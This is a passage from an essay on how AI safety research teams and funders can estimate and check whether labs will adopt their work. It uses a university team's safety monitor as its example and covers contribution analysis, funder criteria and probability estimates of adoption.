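General interest in a topic, such as a full room at a conference talk or a lab's blog post about the importance of monitoring, is weak evidence that a lab will use a given project's work. It shows that people still care about the topic, but nearly every lab expresses concern about misuse, including labs that would never look at an outsider's code.

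A named person can tell the team what false-alarm rate the lab could accept and who else would have to agree. The team will learn more by asking what would stop this person from using the monitor than by asking whether they like the idea. The person may still change jobs or turn out to have no say over the product.

A lab's stated requirement is evidence that doesn't depend on one employee. Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* lists tests the company wanted from outsiders, including some that check how well classifiers pick out truly harmful answers and whether they can recognise information that has both harmless and dangerous uses. After reading this, the university team might decide to build a set of test questions instead of a monitor. But a public list attracts many teams with the same idea, it goes out of date, and a lab that publishes one hasn't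 promised to use what it gets.

The user gives something up when it provides data or staff time, though it matters whose time it is. Under the Alignment Project, a fund run by the British AI Security Institute, each shortlisted applicant worked with a "Research Sponsor" for four weeks, according to the institute's *How to apply*. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, so 41 applicants got the help but no grant. The institute clearly wanted good proposals, but its help didn't commit it to using the results. For the monitor, an hour a week from an engineer who runs a lab's existing filters would be better evidence than a month from someone who manages grants.

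If the team has a crude prototype of the monitor, it can run a trial before the main project. Two weeks on a lab's own traffic would show whether the idea works on real prompts, but not whether the people who run the product would accept the monitor, particularly if only the safety team took part.

Past use of similar work shows that an organisation can adopt what an outsider produces. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected* gives two examples from the funder's own grants. The British and American AI Safety Institutes ran LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, and Cybench, a test of hacking, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Someone building a new hacking test can therefore be fairly confident that these institutes run outsiders' tests. The university team can't infer much from this about its monitor, because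 running a test is far easier than building a monitor into a product.

Past use is stronger evidence than a trial because many obstacles come after the trial. But if the past work came from a team with much better connections, a successful trial of the current project's prototype would be more convincing.

### After the result is out

Once the monitor is public, the team can look for signs of actual use. The table ranks them from weakest to strongest.

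| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| A lab's paper cites the monitor | Somebody at the lab knew about it | That anyone ran it, since researchers also cite work they rejected |
| The team says a lab uses it | Private use that nobody else would report | That the team is right about the extent of the use, or will still be right in a year |
| The lab says it uses it | That the lab had adopted it by that date | How much traffic it screens, or whether the lab already had something as good |
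| Public code or a system card describes it | Which version the lab uses, and on which model | That it runs everywhere it should |
| A decision changed because of it | That the research made a difference | That the new decision reduced harm |

The last kind of evidence is rare because it requires a record of what the lab had planned beforehand. Without that record, outsiders can only guess, as with Apollo's advice on the early version of Claude Opus 4. The fourth kind can be misleading. Anthropic's system cards described its weapons filters accurately for most customers during the months when the filters weren't running on contractors' conversations.

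Some use of safety research is secret, so the public can't check it. Coefficient Giving evidently knows of such use, because after naming LAB-Bench and Cybench, it adds that testers have "privately" used other tasks it funded.

Secrecy also hides non-use, because labs rarely announce that they have dropped a tool. If one system card describes a monitor and the next doesn't, the lab may have removed the monitor or just shortened the card. An outsider who counts successes from public documents will therefore miss some tools that labs use and include some that they have abandoned, and there's no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

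A team could reduce the problem by agreeing with the lab at the start that the lab will report, a year after delivery, which of the five levels of use the monitor has reached. The lab could tell the funder in confidence, and the funder could publish totals for 30 projects, which would reveal very little about any one lab's defences.

### Testing a claim of influence

Suppose the team publishes its monitor in March, and a lab announces a similar one in November. Both monitors read the whole conversation and pass doubtful cases to a larger model. The team may want to tell its funder that the lab adopted its work, but nobody can observe what the lab would have built without the team's paper.

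Contribution analysis is a method for such cases. In *Contribution Analysis*, a 2008 brief from the agricultural research initiative ILAC, the evaluator John Mayne argued that asking whether a programme caused a result may be pointless when many other things influenced it. He thought it more useful for managers to ask whether they could reasonably conclude that the programme had made a difference.

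Mayne gave four conditions for answering yes. Applied to the monitor, they are:

1. The theory of change was plausible, and at least some of the important people involved agreed with it.
2. The team did what it had planned, including publishing the code.
3. The expected steps happened, so somebody at the lab read the paper, tested the monitor and used what they learned.
4. The team has examined the other influences on the lab, and has either ruled them out or given them their share of the credit.

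A team can easily document the first two. Mayne thought documenting only these could be enough for a vaccination programme, because earlier research has shown that vaccinated people become immune, but no such research shows that labs install the monitors they can download.

The fourth condition takes the most work in this case, because the lab could have arrived at its monitor in several ways.

| Other explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
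|---|---|---|
| The lab had already designed it | Its code or design documents date from before March | It was building something quite different until April |
| Both teams followed the same earlier paper | The monitors share only what that paper describes | They share a feature that the university team invented |
| A recent attack forced the lab to act | Work on the monitor began the following week | Work began before the attack |
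| The lab cites the team to defend its own choice | Staff found the paper after the design was final | Staff discussed the paper while they were still choosing |

More than one explanation can be true. For example, the lab might have wanted a monitor because of an attack and chosen this design because of the team's paper.

Itad's *Contribution analysis and Bayesian Updating* (2018) combines Mayne's method with a way to quantify confidence. Suppose the team starts with a 20% chance that its paper influenced the lab, or odds of 1 to 4. It then considers how likely each piece of evidence would be if the paper had influenced the lab and if it hadn't.

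New odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the paper had influence ÷ chance if it didn't)

Passing doubtful cases to a larger model is a fairly obvious idea. If a lab would do it 90% of the time with the paper's influence and 60% without, the resemblance raises the team's estimate that the paper influenced the lab from 20% to only 27%. If both monitors also use the same peculiar rule for deciding which cases are doubtful, and a lab would use that rule 50% of the time with the paper's influence and 5% without, that match alone would raise the estimate from 20% to 71%.

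The same arithmetic shows that a lab's silence about the team can be weak evidence that it didn't use the work. If labs credit outside work half the time when they have used it, and never when they haven't, silence lowers the probability of use from 71% to 56%. If a secretive lab gives credit only one time in ten, silence lowers it just to 69%. These numbers are invented, and a hopeful team could easily choose generous ones, so it should write down its numbers before looking at the evidence.

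Even strong evidence that the team's research contributed to a deployment doesn't show what would have happened without the research. Mayne (2012), in *Making causal claims*, calls a programme a contributory cause if it was a necessary part of a package of causes that together were enough to bring about the result. The team's paper could be a necessary part of the package that produced the lab's monitor in November, even if the lab would otherwise have finished a different monitor in January. In that case, the paper would have brought protection forward by only two months.

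Evaluators have used the method to find out whether companies use research. BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* describes a study by Delahais and Toulemonde of two forestry research centres that hoped to make logging in the Congo Basin more sustainable. The evaluators mapped five ways the research might have had an effect, and considered campaigning by international charities as another possible influence. They interviewed 65 people, reviewed 130 documents and carried out three case studies. They found that the centres had contributed most through national forest management standards and the criteria for certifying timber companies. An evaluator who had only asked the companies which papers they used might have missed that influence.

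A small project couldn't afford 65 interviews, but a funder could commission one such study of all its grants. The study would need cooperation from labs, whose staff hold most of the evidence about the other explanations and often can't discuss it. It also wouldn't show how large the effect was. BetterEvaluation warns that the method isn't suitable for estimating how much of a result a programme caused.

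### What funders ask about users

Some AI safety funders ask applicants how people will use their work, but they rarely ask for the kinds of evidence described above.

Britain's AI Security Institute comes closest. It scored proposals to its Alignment Project fund on whether they were "actionable", as well as on relevance, feasibility, originality and team. Applicants had to describe how they would share their findings with important stakeholders or apply them in practice, and the institute told them to consider how the research fitted the needs of industry or regulators. More than 800 applied, and those on the shortlist worked with the institute's staff to sharpen their theories of change. The fund has since closed, and the institute's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

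According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the institute's separate Challenge Fund is for research that has "clear pathways to impact" and wouldn't happen without the grant. The second requirement covers only part of the counterfactual. Even if the university team couldn't build its monitor without the money, a lab might be about to finish an equally good one.

In 2025, Open Philanthropy, which later became Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in its *Request for Proposals*. Applicants began with a 300-word summary, and those invited to continue sent their research plans, organisational structure, timeline and budget. Open Philanthropy said it might also ask how a project addressed the dangers the funder was worried about, but its outline of the process doesn't mention intended users.

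Open Philanthropy's criteria for governance work, however, included the applicant's theory of change, according to a summary of *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*. Open Philanthropy described one category as policies that frontier companies "could volunteer or be required to implement". The difference may reflect a belief that the funder's experts had already considered who would use the research when they chose the technical topics. For example, they prioritized using interpretability on realistic tasks because its practical uses had so far been limited.

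Coefficient Giving's criteria for new evaluations also address use indirectly. A test has to be difficult and relevant to a catastrophic risk. Compatibility with widely used software is only a bonus, though the funder encourages applicants to use Inspect. It suggests spending no more than an hour on the first form and expects a full proposal to take two to six hours. Short forms save researchers a lot of wasted work, but six hours is too little time to arrange a trial at a lab, so applicants will have evidence about a user only if they collected it earlier.

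A funder can ask for the name of one person who might use the result, and then call that person. The funder would learn more from that call than from a written pathway to impact, which anyone can make persuasive.

Funders have published much less about whether anyone used the work they paid for. Coefficient Giving offers LAB-Bench and Cybench as examples, which is useful, but it doesn't say how many of the benchmarks it funded have gone unused. Alignment Project grantees must submit a final report on their findings and overall impact, which the institute checks against the agreed outcomes. That report is due when the project ends, which is probably too early for a lab to have tested the result, let alone relied on it. A second, much shorter report two years later would provide better evidence about adoption.

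### Putting numbers on the monitor

With evidence about its user, the team can estimate the chance of each step towards use. The numbers below are invented, and each is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Team works alone | Lab involved from the start |
|---|---|---|
| The lab hears of the monitor | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| It tests the monitor | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| It finds the monitor good enough | 0.4 | 0.4 |
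| It deploys the monitor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It still uses the monitor when it matters | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **All five steps** | **about 2%** | **about 8%** |

Each of the team's chances is at least 30%, but their product is only 2%. Involving the lab changes only the first two chances, and this nearly quadruples the product. If early advice also improved the monitor and raised the chance of the third step to 60%, the product would reach 12%.

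Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps. A contact at the lab mainly makes the first two steps more likely. A trial is mainly evidence about the third, and past use of similar work is mainly evidence about the fourth. The fifth is the hardest to judge in advance, because labs replace their models and attackers learn. For example, LAB-Bench was nearly too easy soon after government testers used it, since a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten people in two of its five categories.

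The team also has to allow for what the lab would have done anyway. If there is a 50% chance that the lab would have built an equivalent monitor itself, the 8% falls to 4%. A lab that wants a monitor enough to help outsiders build one is also more likely to build its own. Suppose the chance that it would build an equivalent is 50% at the lab that helps, but only 20% at a lab that has shown no interest. Involving the lab then raises the team's chance of making a difference from 1.7% to 4%, a smaller gain than the table shows. The best user may be a lab that wants the monitor but has nobody free to build it.

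Small errors compound across the steps. If the team has overestimated all five chances in the first column by a quarter, the true product is about 0.7%. The team's estimate can also be too low. A lab that has tested the monitor and liked it is more likely to deploy it than a typical lab, so a typical lab's chance of deployment is too low for the fourth step. Multiplying also ignores other routes, such as an engineer finding the monitor in a shared software library.

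### Several labs and small chances

Offering the monitor to four labs makes it more likely that at least one will use it, but perhaps not by much. If each lab had a 2.2% chance of using it and they decided independently, the chance of that would be 8.5%. If all four always made the same decision, the chance would still be 2.2%.

Labs' decisions about adopting safety research are partly linked. Labs face some of the same laws and attackers, hire one another's staff, and would all dislike the same false alarms. They also copy one another. According to Bengio and colleagues, the number of companies with a frontier safety framework more than doubled in 2025, which would be unlikely if each had decided independently.

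This doesn't change the average number of labs that use the monitor, but it makes complete failure and widespread success both more likely. That could be good if safety depends on the least careful lab, because the team then needs all four labs to adopt the monitor, which almost never happens if the labs decide independently. It also means that getting the first lab to adopt a technique may be worth extra effort, even if that lab is already careful.

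A project with a 4% chance of success can still be worth funding. The British institute's Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000, and at that price such a project costs £5 million per success. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much harm the monitor would prevent and what else the money could buy. Suppose a student could spend £5,000 testing a simple improvement to existing monitors, with a 0.5% chance that a lab would adopt it and wouldn't have thought of it otherwise. The student's project is eight times less likely to succeed, but it costs £1 million per success, so it would be the better buy if both successes were equally valuable.

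Some funders openly accept such odds. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* lists "hits-based giving", which means backing many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few do enormous good. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds AI safety projects, says it often favours high-risk, high-reward work.

This reasoning gets less reliable as the chances get smaller. Nobody can really tell a 0.5% chance from a 0.05% chance, and at 0.05% the student's project would cost £10 million per success. A team that relies on a very small chance should therefore keep the project cheap and find out quickly whether the first step will succeed.

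### When to change the plan

Before starting, the team could ask people at several labs, "If the monitor worked as well as we hope, would you spend two weeks testing it?" A clear no is useful, especially if it comes with a reason. The team can learn almost nothing from an unanswered email, because busy people ignore good ideas too.

The team should look for another user if the lab already has an equivalent, if nobody there has permission to install outside code, or if the team's only contact leaves and no colleague takes over. A smaller lab might have no monitor. METR or an AI Safety Institute might want the attacks the team wrote to test its own monitor.

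Other answers are good reasons to redesign the project's output. An engineer might like the idea but say that the monitor has to handle very long prompts, or that reading the model's internals would require agreement from ten teams. Three labs might say that they have plenty of monitors but no good way to compare them.

The team should stop if a much simpler method works as well, as Google DeepMind's researchers found when they compared sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes. It should also stop if several informed people at different organisations wouldn't test even a perfect version of its method, unless the team has a realistic plan for a law or a customer to change their minds.

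It is much easier to be honest about these conditions before the work begins. After 18 months, a team that has hired people and promised its funder a monitor will find reasons to finish the monitor. If the team writes down in the first month what would count as failure, and sets a date to check, it will have a harder time explaining the failure away.

### The objection from basic research

Some of the most useful research would fail all these tests at the start, because nobody at a lab asks for an idea that doesn't exist yet. In 2017, the researchers who introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback used it to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. They couldn't have named the chatbot that would make their method famous. If funders require projects to identify a user too early, they will favour small improvements to things labs already have, which the labs are most likely to make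 themselves. Labs also focus mainly on today's models, while some safety research concerns future systems on which today's methods may fail.

The British institute scored proposals on actionability and still funded projects in mathematics, learning theory and economics, which shows that a funder can ask about use without excluding such work. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are developing a training method that settles on solutions according to a known probability distribution. If it works, developers might be able to predict and steer what a model learns. Silverstein and Ganguli plan to test the method at a meaningful scale and see whether predictability gives any practical control. That experiment is worth doing even if no lab has promised to train a product this way. The institute's definition of "actionable" allows for it, because research can qualify by helping people develop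 safe AI, even without an immediate application.

Basic research also relies on the adoption assumption. The first users of Silverstein and Ganguli's method would probably be other researchers, who might test it on larger models or show where it fails. A funder can reasonably ask who those researchers are and what result would persuade them to continue, then ask again after a year. An earlier practical test of sparse autoencoders would have helped Google DeepMind's team without requiring a product team to commit to anything.

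The objection is strongest when a funder demands a letter from a lab, or a high chance of deployment, before a new idea has had its first experiment. It is much weaker for the university team, because a monitor is a tool for a job that labs already do. If the team's application promises that a lab will be using the monitor in two years, the funder can reasonably ask which lab.
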